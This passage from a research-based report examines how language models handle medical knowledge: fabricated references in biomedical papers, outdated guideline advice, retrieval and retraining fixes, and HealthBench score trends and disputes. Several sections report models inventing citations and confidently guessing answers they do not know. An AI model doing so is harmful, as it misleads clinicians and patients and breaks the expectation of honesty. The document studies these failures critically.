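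The software flagged 4,046 references as fabricated in 2,810 papers. Its precision was 91%, based on three reviewers' checks of a sample of 500 entries, so a few hundred of the 4,046 may be false alarms.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Most of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but 18 of the 30 checked in a 2025 paper on urinary surgery were fabricated, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). All 18 were on the paper's narrow topic and listed real urologists as authors. Review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers, which matters because guideline panels rely on reviews.

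The true number is probably much higher, because Topaz and colleagues examined only references with a PubMed number. An invented article has no PubMed number, so they could count it only if its reference listed a false one.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a method that doesn't depend on PubMed numbers. They measured the share of references whose titles they couldn't find anywhere, then subtracted the share from before ChatGPT, when titles were usually unfindable because of formatting faults or database gaps. By August 2025, the excess in PubMed Central was 0.27% of references, or about 1 in 370. Topaz's figures for the last quarter of 2025 work out at about 1 in 7,700, a twentieth of that rate.

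Zhao's method can't identify which references are invented, and it would overestimate their number if authors had begun to cite more works that databases don't cover. But in preprints in physics, mathematics and computing, the excess was larger in papers whose wording suggested the use of a language model, which supports the interpretation by Zhao and colleagues. They estimate that papers in PubMed Central and three preprint collections contained 146,932 invented references in 2025. When biology preprints with such references later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained despite the journals' checks.

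### Invented references as evidence of machine authorship

People also make mistakes in references. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite older studies in which 4% to 48% of journal references contained errors, so a wrong year or page number doesn't show who wrote a text. But if a reference gives a title, authors and a journal for an article that no database contains, that is strong evidence that a language model helped with the text, because a careless mistake wouldn't produce all of those details.

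An invented reference doesn't prove that a model was used. An author may have copied the reference from someone else's paper or made it up. Topaz and colleagues found patterns typical of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, and these could have invented references with or without a model.

An invented reference also doesn't show how much of the text a model wrote. Topaz told the journalist Lin Zichen (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had once used a chatbot to polish his own commentary. He knew that chatbots invent references and checked them all, but he missed a false one that the chatbot had added. A journal editor questioned it, and the experience led him to start the audit.

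A clean reference list is almost no evidence that a paper was written without a language model. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated from word counts that 77% of biomedical papers in 2025 showed traces of one. Topaz's software found a fabricated reference in 0.2% of that year's papers. Even if models caused every one of these, fabricated references would appear in only about 1 in 350 of the papers written with a model's help.

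Readers also have to look up a reference to benefit from it, and most readers in the blind tests judged style rather than content. Naser found that invented references had slightly fewer authors and more recent dates, but the best single feature, the year, had an AUROC of only 0.62. A program combining 27 such features reached 0.88, which is good enough to choose references for checking but not to accuse an author.

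Journals can automate the search, and *The Lancet* already screens submissions for references that it can't find in databases. Its deputy editor Sabine Kleinert told Lin (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, that current tools still miss some realistic fake references. The journal rejects manuscripts with inappropriate invented references, even after accepting them. Of the published papers with fabricated references, 98.4% had no correction or retraction at the time of Topaz's audit.

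## Advice that new evidence has overturned

In March 2023, Chen, Kann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) 104 questions about cancer treatment (*Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information*, 2023). They marked its answers against the 2021 edition of a guideline from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres. The guideline had since changed, but they used the 2021 edition because the model's knowledge cutoff was September 2021.

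The questions covered 26 descriptions of breast, prostate and lung cancer, each worded four ways. Three oncologists scored every answer, and the majority decided. GPT-3.5 recommended at least one treatment in 102 answers, and all 102 included a treatment from the guideline. But 35 of them (34.3%) also included one that didn't agree with it. In 13 of the 104 answers (12.5%), the oncologists found a hallucinated treatment, defined as one that wasn't part of any recommended treatment. Most of these were local treatment for advanced disease, targeted drugs or immunotherapy, so GPT-3.5 was usually recommending real types of treatment for cases where they didn't apply.

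The scores are quite noisy. All three oncologists agreed on only 62% of them, and disagreements often arose because an answer didn't make clear which treatments belonged together. The wording of the question may also have mattered. GPT-3.5 hallucinated a treatment in 1 of 26 answers when the question mentioned the NCCN and in 6 of 26 when it just asked "What is the treatment for" the disease, although with so few answers the difference could be chance.

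Grading against the 2021 edition of the guideline separates the model's errors from the age of its training data, but it also counts advice that became outdated after that edition as correct. Suppose the 2021 edition recommended drug A for a type of lung cancer and a later edition replaced it with drug B. If GPT-3.5 recommended drug A in March 2023, the oncologists would have marked the answer correct even though it was outdated. The 34.3% includes no errors of this kind. Chen and colleagues checked whether any of the hallucinated treatments had since been added to the guideline, and none had. They don't report checking whether any treatments they marked correct had since been removed.

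### Questions whose answers changed

Measuring outdated advice requires questions whose answers have changed. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) takes its questions from Cochrane, an international organization that publishes systematic reviews and updates many of them as new trials appear.

MedRevQA is a set of 16,501 questions built from the abstracts of all the Cochrane reviews that PubMed listed from 2000 to January 2024. GPT-4o-mini turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked 100 randomly chosen items and found 95 of the questions and 92 of the verdicts correct.

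Most of the reviews (12,122) had no second version. The other 4,379 formed 1,535 groups of successive reviews of the same question. In a third of the groups, the verdict had changed at some point. These 512 groups became a second set, MedChangeQA, and the annotators checked all of them by hand. The most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite verdict.

Eight models then answered the questions without documents or web access. GPT-4o was the only one from OpenAI, so the results don't cover GPT-3.5 or the original GPT-4. Vladika and colleagues scored the 512 changed questions twice, once against the latest verdicts and once against the old ones. Each score in the table is the average F1 across the three verdicts, out of 100.

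| Model | All 16,501 questions | 512 changed, latest verdicts | 512 changed, old verdicts | Answers that matched the old verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.9 | 31.1 | 34.1 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 45.7 | 33.7 | 33.9 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.3 | 34.1 | 26.7 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.7 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 43.8 | 32.2 | 33.9 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 37.9 | 33.2 | 29.3 | 32.0% |
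| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 36.5 | 33.1 | 35.9 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 40.9 | 35.3 | 36.3 | 37.1% |

The scores are weak evidence for Vladika and colleagues' conclusion that all eight models relied on outdated knowledge. Six of the models scored higher when graded against the old verdicts than against the new ones. But a program that picked one of the three verdicts at random would score about 33 on the questions whose verdicts had changed, whichever set was used for grading, and none of the models did much better than that.

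GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 matched the old verdict about 40% of the time, more than chance would explain. But 46% of the old verdicts were "not enough information", compared with 31% of the latest ones, so a model that often gave that answer would match more old verdicts regardless of what it had learned. Llama scored 7.4 points higher with the latest verdicts than with the old ones, and a tendency to avoid "not enough information" could explain much of that gap. A program that always answered "supported" would score 4.8 points higher with the latest verdicts.

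The pattern by year is better evidence. Vladika and colleagues averaged five models' scores on the full set by review year, and every year after 2016 had a lower average than any year before it. But the questions from recent reviews may be harder, which would also lower the scores.

### A verdict that went backwards

One of the 512 questions concerns necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease that destroys part of the bowel in premature babies. A 2014 Cochrane review concluded that probiotics (live bacteria given with the milk) prevent severe cases and that the evidence "strongly supports a change in practice". The 2023 update rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and called for further large trials to inform policy, so the verdict changed from "supported" to "not enough information".

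Mistral 24B, released in January 2025, answered "supported" and cited the 2014 review. That review exists, so a reader checking for invented references would have found nothing wrong. To see the error, the reader would have had to look for a later edition.

The new verdict is debatable, though. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to choose a definite verdict even when the reviewers' certainty was low or moderate, so the verdict might have remained "supported" after the update. Mistral's actual error was presenting the older, more confident conclusion as current.

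GPT-4o used the word "Cochrane" in 2 of its 16,501 answers, compared with 783 of Mistral's. It mostly referred to unnamed "studies", so readers couldn't tell how old the evidence was.

When the evidence on a question has changed, a model's wrong answer is not always the outdated one. In 2006, Cochrane reviewers found very little evidence for or against routinely giving malaria drugs to people with sickle cell disease in regions with malaria. By 2019 they had concluded that the practice was beneficial. Llama 3.3 answered that research advises against it. Vladika and colleagues present this answer as outdated, but it matches neither the 2006 conclusion nor the 2019 one.

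### Why a later cutoff doesn't solve the problem

A late knowledge cutoff means the training data can include the newer evidence, but it doesn't remove the older evidence. According to Vladika and colleagues, the models' training data ran into 2023, and the great majority of the latest verdicts were older than that. The models had probably processed both versions of most reviews.

Next-word training favours whichever version appears more often. Suppose 100 documents name the first-choice drug for a disease. Ninety date from before the guideline changed and name drug A, and ten name drug B. If the model gives drug A the probability *p* and drug B the rest, its average loss on these passages is

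−(0.9 ln *p* + 0.1 ln(1 − *p*))

which is lowest when *p* is 0.9. A model that had learned these documents perfectly would still favour the old drug by nine to one, even with a cutoff long after the change. A date in the question, or a mention of the new guideline, can shift the odds towards drug B, but patients seldom supply either.

The training data of OLMo 2, which its developers have published, offer some support for this explanation. Vladika and colleagues searched the data for the title of every review in MedRevQA. The number of appearances fell almost steadily with the year of the review, presumably because older reviews have had more time to spread through websites and other papers. However, an update that kept its predecessor's title would get the same count. The search shows that older reviews are more widely copied, but not that old conclusions outnumber new ones on the same question.

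Accuracy also declines on newer clinical guidelines. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions on differences between current guidelines and earlier editions by the same organization. Each question has one option that matches the current edition, one that matches the earlier edition, two that are plausible but wrong, and "I don't know". Accuracy fell gradually as the current guidelines became more recent, without a sharp drop at the model's cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest, as Vladika's team does, that newer guidance appears less often in training data.

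GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15% and one of the two other wrong ones 3%. About 84% of its wrong choices were therefore outdated recommendations, compared with the third expected if it had picked randomly among the three wrong options. A model is naturally more likely to choose a superseded recommendation than an invented one, but this is still clearer evidence of outdated knowledge than the Cochrane scores. GPT-4.1 had nearly the same results. GPT-4o chose the outdated option only 8% of the time, partly because it answered "I don't know" to 37% of the questions.

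A later training cutoff does help with some revisions. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* tested models with 363 questions on what changed between the August 2021 and June 2023 editions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 guideline. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose training data ended before the second edition, did significantly worse than GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B, which all scored above 90%.

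The study attributes the difference to more recent training data. But the newer models are more capable in other ways, so the later cutoff may explain only part of it. COVID-19 is also an unusually easy case. Researchers and journalists wrote so much about it that the new advice probably appeared in the training data many times, which wouldn't happen with a revised guideline on a rare disease.

### Models confuse the dates of advice

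Guan and colleagues also asked models what the earlier edition of a guideline had recommended, giving that edition's year in the question. The models' accuracy was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current editions. The outdated recommendation was the correct answer here, and a model that always gave the current one would have scored zero, so these results don't measure how often models give outdated advice.

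The result seems to contradict the idea that older advice dominates the training data. One possible reason is that many of the "current" guidelines were old, with the earliest from 2008. A recommendation from 2010 that replaced one from 2004 has had plenty of time to appear in more documents than its predecessor. New advice would then be most underrepresented in the first years after a revision, when patients are most likely to receive the old advice by mistake.

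The low scores do show that models have trouble connecting a recommendation with its date. In a further test, Guan and colleagues presented an old and a new recommendation and asked, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether each was valid. GPT-5 switched from the old to the new in about the right year for only 3.6% of guideline pairs. For 78%, its answers fitted no consistent pattern, not even a switch in the wrong year or a constant preference for the newer advice.

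A physician reviewing an old record may need to know whether a treatment was appropriate in 2016, and a model with this weakness could judge it by another year's standards. The weakness also makes it harder for a model to discard the older of two recommendations it has learned.

### Giving the model the new guideline

Retrieval should help because a model given the current guideline doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. In a simple trial, Vladika and colleagues searched PubMed for each of the 512 changed questions and added the first abstract to the prompt. Scores measured against the latest verdicts rose by 3 to 16 points. GPT-4o's score rose from 31.1 to 39.8, which is better than guessing but still poor. The first search result may be an older review or another kind of article.

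More elaborate search tools didn't reliably do better. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to ToolUniverse and Biomni, two systems that can search the medical literature. GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines rose from 79.7% to 85.3% with ToolUniverse but fell to 76.6% with Biomni. GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by about a point either way. In one failure the researchers traced, the software had found the correct guideline, but a web search added conflicting documents, and the model's answer was wrong.

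Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, measured how much a model's management plans depend on which document it is given. They used BMJ Best Practice, an online reference work for clinicians, and found 140 topics whose American edition had changed in substance between December 2025 and September 2026. They generated 630 patient scenarios from these topics and had seven Gemini models write a management plan for each scenario.

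| What the model received | Plans that followed the new advice (average of seven models) |
|---|---|
| Only the patient's details | 70.9% |
| Results of a web search | 75.5% |
| The revised text | 85.9% |
| The superseded text | No average given, but every model did well below its own score with only the patient's details |

The web search improved results less than a third as much as the revised text did. Bergamaschi and colleagues explain that a single search can miss a recent revision or return older sources that compete with it. The last row matters to any hospital that connects a model to its own library of guidelines, because the model may do worse than it would with no library if nobody removes the old editions.

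The researchers work for Google or with its staff, and Google's models wrote the scenarios, answered them and graded the answers. In a separate check, the grading software gave the same rating as physicians to 178 of 200 plans, so the grades are probably sound on average, though that check didn't focus on recently changed advice.

Even with the revised text, about one plan in seven fell short of the new advice. A full guideline covers many kinds of patient, and the model has to find the part that applies. On the study's main set of 3,200 scenarios, which didn't focus on revisions, every model did better with the relevant extract than with the whole text. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 96.2% with the exact extract and 83.1% with only the patient's details. In practice, a person or a program has to pick that extract.

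### Recognizing a revision and applying it

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested whether models could update medical advice without making them search for the evidence. Their test, ChronoEvo, has 1,709 revised recommendations, which they extracted from guideline histories in Guan's collection. For each one, the models received the old recommendation, its year and the relevant evidence from the new guideline, and had to write the updated recommendation.

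Zeng and colleagues scored whether each answer reflected the substance of the change (recognizing the revision), agreed with the new recommendation (clinical correctness), and included every clinically important part (applying the revision fully). For example, suppose a guideline used to recommend a drug for all adults and now recommends it only for adults over 65 with normal kidney function. The answer "only for adults over 65" recognizes the revision but doesn't fully apply it, and could harm a 70-year-old with kidney disease.

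The table gives half of the 14 models.

| Model | Recognized the revision | Fully applied | Gap between recognized and fully applied (points) | Clinically correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 50.7% | 36.7 | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 58.5% | 32.3 | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 63.2% | 30.8 | 83.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 60.4% | 33.7 | 82.6% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 67.5% | 26.4 | 84.6% |
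| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 75.9% | 21.3 | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 77.9% | 20.1 | 91.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, recognized almost every revision but fully applied only 77.9%. The 20.1-point gap between recognizing and fully applying revisions overstates the danger, because many incomplete answers were still clinically correct. It is more worrying that 8.4% of answers were clinically incorrect even though the model had the new evidence in its prompt. MedGemma, which Google trained for medicine, did no better than general models of similar size.

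Repeating old advice explains only a small part of these failures. Qwen3-4B, the model that Zeng and colleagues examined most closely, failed to apply 41.5% of revisions fully but kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers. Many of the other failures were omissions, such as a missing condition, or errors in the strength of the recommendation. Outdated content was most common when a guideline changed the strength or certainty of existing advice (10.7%) and least common when it added something new (3.0%). A change to a word like "should" or "may" is easy to overlook when the rest of the sentence stays the same.

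Zeng and colleagues then explicitly instructed Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence over the old recommendation. With this instruction, outdated content fell to 4.3% and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, but the share of revisions the model applied in full detail barely changed, from 58.5% to 59.3%.

GPT-5 extracted the revisions, checked them and scored the answers, so the scores could favour OpenAI's own models. But the gap between recognizing revisions and fully applying them doesn't depend on GPT-5. Two surgeons judged 300 of the answers and found a larger gap, with 92.3% recognized and 52.0% fully applied. They considered 61 of the 144 incomplete answers clinically incorrect. The sample included extra cases of the harder kinds of revision, so these rates don't apply to the whole set.

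### Training the model again

Developers can also train a model on the new advice. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared this with retrieval in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*. They took 195 current recommendations, mainly on diabetes and infections in people with HIV, and wrote a contradictory version of each, for instance by changing an age limit or a blood sugar threshold. A language model turned both versions into 4,290 patient scenarios, forming a test called DriftMedQA. The models being tested had to endorse or reject the advice in each scenario.

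GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the altered advice, so it agreed with about three in five altered recommendations. The average of its two rates was 65%, the highest of the seven models. Random answers would average 50%. Ministral-8B rejected 80% of the altered advice, but its average was no higher than 60%, so it endorsed at most 40% of the current advice and seems to have rejected most advice, whether current or altered.

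These results provide little evidence about outdated knowledge. The altered recommendations never appeared in a real guideline, so the models can't have learned them from old editions. The test measures whether a model detects a wrong detail. Wu and colleagues renamed the test ConflictMedQA when they published the study at a conference in November 2025, and they described the altered advice as incorrect in the abstract.

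To test retrieval, Wu and colleagues gave each model the two most relevant entries from a list of the 195 current recommendations. The right one was among them 92% of the time. All the models tested with retrieval endorsed more of the current advice, but the effect on altered advice was mixed. Among pairs in which a model endorsed at least one of the two contradictory versions, the share in which it endorsed both rose with retrieval from 34% to 40% for Ministral-8B and from 45% to 70% for Llama-3-8B. A small model may treat a retrieved recommendation that closely resembles the altered one as confirmation of it, and miss the one detail that differs.

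The further training used direct preference optimization, which shows a model a good and a bad answer to the same question. If *p* is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer and *p*₀ the probability that the original model gave it, the training lowers

−ln σ(*β* [ln(*p*(good)/*p*₀(good)) − ln(*p*(bad)/*p*₀(bad))])

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *β* is a constant that sets how strongly the preference counts. The value falls as the model shifts probability from the bad answer to the good one, relative to where it started. Here the good answer endorsed the current advice and the bad one endorsed the altered version.

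On its own, this training barely reduced Llama-3-8B's contradictions (from 45% to 43%). Together with retrieval, it cut them to 26%, and cut Ministral-8B's to 10%. The combination also gave all three trained models their best overall accuracy. But Wu and colleagues trained them on the same 195 pairs until they got every one right, and the test scenarios used those pairs again. The experiment shows that small models can apply memorized advice to new patients. A real guideline revision would require another round of training, and Wu and colleagues couldn't apply the method to GPT-4o because OpenAI doesn't release the model's weights.

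Training a model on one set of updates can also affect its other abilities. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) used several methods to update the small model Qwen3-4B with current NCCN guidance. They then tested it on 1,992 cancer-staging cases and on HealthBench Professional, a general test based on clinicians' conversations with chatbots.

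| Method | Cancer staging | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Further training (best format) | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Retrieval (two methods) | 59.6% and 60.0% | 0.177 and 0.195 |
| Knowledge editing (two methods) | 63.8% and 57.9% | 0.099 and 0.087 |

Knowledge editing is meant to change a model's responses to particular facts without affecting its other responses. In this test, it cut the general score by more than half. The best training format grouped several similar patients with one shared list of answers, so the model had to learn which details separate one recommendation from another. This format's advantage over retrieval may not hold for larger models, which make better use of documents.

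The updated model did worse on one test, possibly because the test's answer key is outdated. MedGUIDE, an older benchmark, includes cases of non-small cell lung cancer, and the NCCN guideline for this cancer has changed a great deal. After the training, the model's accuracy on these cases fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, while its accuracy on Huang and colleagues' own cases of the same cancer rose from 44.8% to 58.4%. Huang and colleagues say that MedGUIDE's answers for this cancer are largely outdated, so a model loses points for giving current advice. But GPT-5.4 scored 82.1% against the same answer key, so either it still gives mostly old advice on this cancer or the key is less outdated than Huang and colleagues believe.

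## One test run on successive models

Results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are hard to compare with results for later models because the task usually changed too. Hack's urologists recognized fewer machine-written abstracts than Gao's reviewers had, but the newer models also had real studies to summarize. To find out whether models have improved, researchers have to give them all the same questions and grade the answers the same way. OpenAI has done roughly this for health advice with HealthBench, a test it released in May 2025. Scores are available for models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026.

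### How physicians wrote the criteria

HealthBench has 5,000 realistic conversations about health in 49 languages, and the model being tested has to answer the last message in each. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries, who wrote a separate list of criteria for every conversation. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) gives two examples of what the criteria cover: facts that the answer has to include and technical jargon that it should avoid. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, according to TechRound. The physicians set these values by how important they thought each criterion was, and GPT-4.1 decides which ones an answer meets, as Digital Health Insights explains. The score is then

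score = (points earned − penalties) / highest possible points

For example, suppose a user describes crushing chest pain. One criterion might give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance immediately, and another might give 4 points for using plain language. A third might deduct 6 points for stating that the pain is certainly a heart attack. An answer that told the user to call an ambulance immediately, but used technical language and said the pain was certainly a heart attack, would score 10 − 6 = 4 out of 14 possible points, or 29%.

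When a model scores 29% on HealthBench, much of the missing 71% may be due to omissions or poor communication rather than false statements. HealthBench scores therefore can't be converted into error rates like those in the studies of discharge summaries.

### Scores from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-6 Astra

The table gives scores before any adjustment for length. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 conversations that OpenAI chose because models of the time did badly on them. HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated.

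| Model | Full set | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% | 91.5% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4% | 33.8% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6% | 31.1% | 95.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9% | 34.2% | 95.4% |

The GPT-3.5 Turbo score comes from DAIR.AI's summary of *HealthBench*, and the next three rows come from a chart that OpenAI published with its gpt-oss models. The last three come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

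On the full set, GPT-4o scored twice as high as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, scored nearly twice as high as GPT-4o. Easier questions can't explain these gains. A 2023 study of GPT-3.5's health advice is therefore a poor guide to the quality of advice from o3 or newer models.

After o3, the full-set score stopped rising. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, a level at which noise in the grading hides any further improvement. Another explanation is length. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI now also reports adjusted scores. For the full set, with *L* as the average length of an answer in characters, the adjustment is

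adjusted score = score − 2.99 × (*L* − 2,000) / 500

GPT-5.5's answers averaged 2,313 characters and GPT-6 Astra's 1,760. Adjusting for length lowers GPT-5.5's score to 56.5 and raises Astra's to 58.3, which reverses their order. The chart with o3's score doesn't give o3's answer length. If its answers averaged more than about 2,250 characters, o3 would also fall below Astra.

The adjustment makes the newest models look better than the older ones, but the differences are still tiny. Astra's adjusted score is 1.3 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores after launch because it had configured the test wrongly. One of those scores, on HealthBench Professional, also changed by 1.3 points.

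GPT-4o's answers on HealthBench Hard may have had some value despite its score of zero, because penalties can cancel the points an answer earns. OpenAI also chose the conversations in that subset for their difficulty, which lowers the scores of earlier models. On the Consensus criteria, GPT-4o already scored 88.7%, so later models had little room to improve.

HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' uses of chatbots, still shows clear gains. Length-adjusted scores rose from 51.8 for GPT-5.5 to 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says that gains on this test have been much better at predicting gains on its other, unpublished tests. OpenAI also ran the test on competitors' models, and its *GPT-6 Astra* reports 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 52.1 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

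Some of the rise may come from how OpenAI selected the tasks. According to the abstract reproduced by Wizwand, OpenAI included tasks that were difficult for its recent models at about 3.5 times their rate among the 15,079 candidates. A model can fail a task partly by chance, and a later model of equal ability would pass some of those tasks. The scores of OpenAI's older models are therefore artificially low.

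OpenAI also used physicians as graders in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). One group of physicians answered health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A second group compared those answers with answers from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in total. The second group rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the version then available to free users, above both the physicians and the older models. Using physicians avoids the problem of having a model grade the answers, though OpenAI still chose the questions and ran the comparison.

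### General-purpose models against two clinical products

The best-known independent use of HealthBench appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 and led to a public dispute. In *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The journal's *Peer Review File* contains the reviewers' objections and the researchers' replies.

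The study used 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 500 single-message HealthBench conversations. It also used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into the hospital's own version of GPT during their work. Twelve physicians rated the answers to the clinicians' questions from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written each one. The HealthBench scores come from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

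| System | HealthBench sample | Physicians' rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 |

On MedQA, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%.

GPT-5.2's 88.0% is far above the 58.4% that OpenAI reported for the newer GPT-5.5 on the full set. Vishwanath and colleagues left out longer conversations and had three models vote on each criterion instead of having GPT-4.1 grade it, which probably explains the difference. HealthBench scores are comparable only if the conversations and the grading were the same.

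An anonymous reviewer objected that OpenAI built HealthBench, that an OpenAI model was the only grader in the first version of the study, and that an OpenAI model ranked first. MedQA and HealthBench are also both public, so their questions and answers might have been in the general-purpose models' training data. Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding the three-model panel and the hospital questions, which had never been public. But the panel consisted of the same three models that the study was testing, and the reviewer considered the physicians' ratings the real remedy. The researchers agreed to treat those ratings as their main evidence.

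All twelve physicians ranked the three general-purpose models above the two clinical products, which supports the main result. Their ratings did not support GPT-5.2's large lead on HealthBench, since the differences among those three models were not significant. HealthBench may favour its developer's models, though the physicians also rated answers to different questions.

OpenEvidence objected that HealthBench rewards arbitrary choices of style. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, quotes the company's example of an answer that scored 20% "worse" for not using a specific email header. He also notes that OpenEvidence had advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam, which makes it awkward for the company to dismiss exam-style tests.

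Style could have affected the physicians' ratings too. OpenEvidence scored lowest for clarity (2.84), and Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved in the study, told the journalist Spichak (*Generalist Versus Specialist*, 2026) that more fluent and conversational models would have an advantage. The reviewer had suggested matching the length or format of the answers. Vishwanath and colleagues declined because clinicians who use these products have to read the answers as they come. Using unedited answers is reasonable for choosing a product, but it makes the study less useful for measuring medical knowledge.

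The physicians did note problems of substance. Vishwanath and colleagues sorted 101 notes on low-scoring answers into categories, and a note could go into more than one. They counted 55 cases of incomplete clinical content and 33 omissions of safety-critical information, but only 20 factual errors and 4 hallucinations. OpenEvidence accounted for 12 of the safety-critical omissions and GPT-5.2 for 4. Writing a note was optional, so these numbers aren't error rates.

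The study has two further weaknesses. The researchers tested the general-purpose models in February 2026, but for MedQA and HealthBench they used answers collected from the clinical products between September and November 2025. They collected new answers for the hospital questions, so this gap didn't affect the physicians' ratings. But the hospital questions came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a version of GPT, and who may have asked it the kinds of question it answers well.

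The conflict-of-interest dispute is harder to judge from outside. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and said that the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, then published the paper after it refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, told Spichak that they stood by the study and had disclosed relevant interests as their institution and the journal required. UpToDate criticized the study for its small sample and for publishing only some of the hospital questions, which meant others couldn't reproduce it.

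A later preprint found the opposite, with OpenEvidence ahead of the general-purpose models. OpenEvidence helped design and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers. Most of the questions came from its own users. In both studies, the winning side included the kind of system that clinicians had originally asked. A comparison would be more convincing if it collected questions before clinicians chose where to ask them.

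Neither study tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so neither measures progress since 2023. They do show that current systems rank differently depending on who asks the questions and how the answers are graded.

### Guessing instead of declining

Models that give better answers on HealthBench may still invent facts. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, uses a general-knowledge test called AA-Omniscience to measure how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The firm reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

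The firm calls this the hallucination rate, but it isn't the share of all answers that are wrong. If a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and guesses on a share *h* of the rest, then

wrong answers as a share of all questions = (1 − *a*) × *h*

A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other 20 gives about 12 wrong answers. A weaker model that answers 40 correctly and guesses on 20% of the other 60 also gives 12. If the weaker model guessed as often as the stronger one, it would give about 35. A more capable model can therefore make fewer false statements and still be just as likely to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

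All four models came from leading developers in the same season, yet their rates differed by a factor of about 15. Capability alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Developers can train a model to answer or to decline, and the usual test scoring rewards answering. Naser's study of references also found no steady improvement from one model generation to the next.

These rates shouldn't be applied to discharge summaries, because a model that seldom guesses at facts could still add details that aren't in the note.

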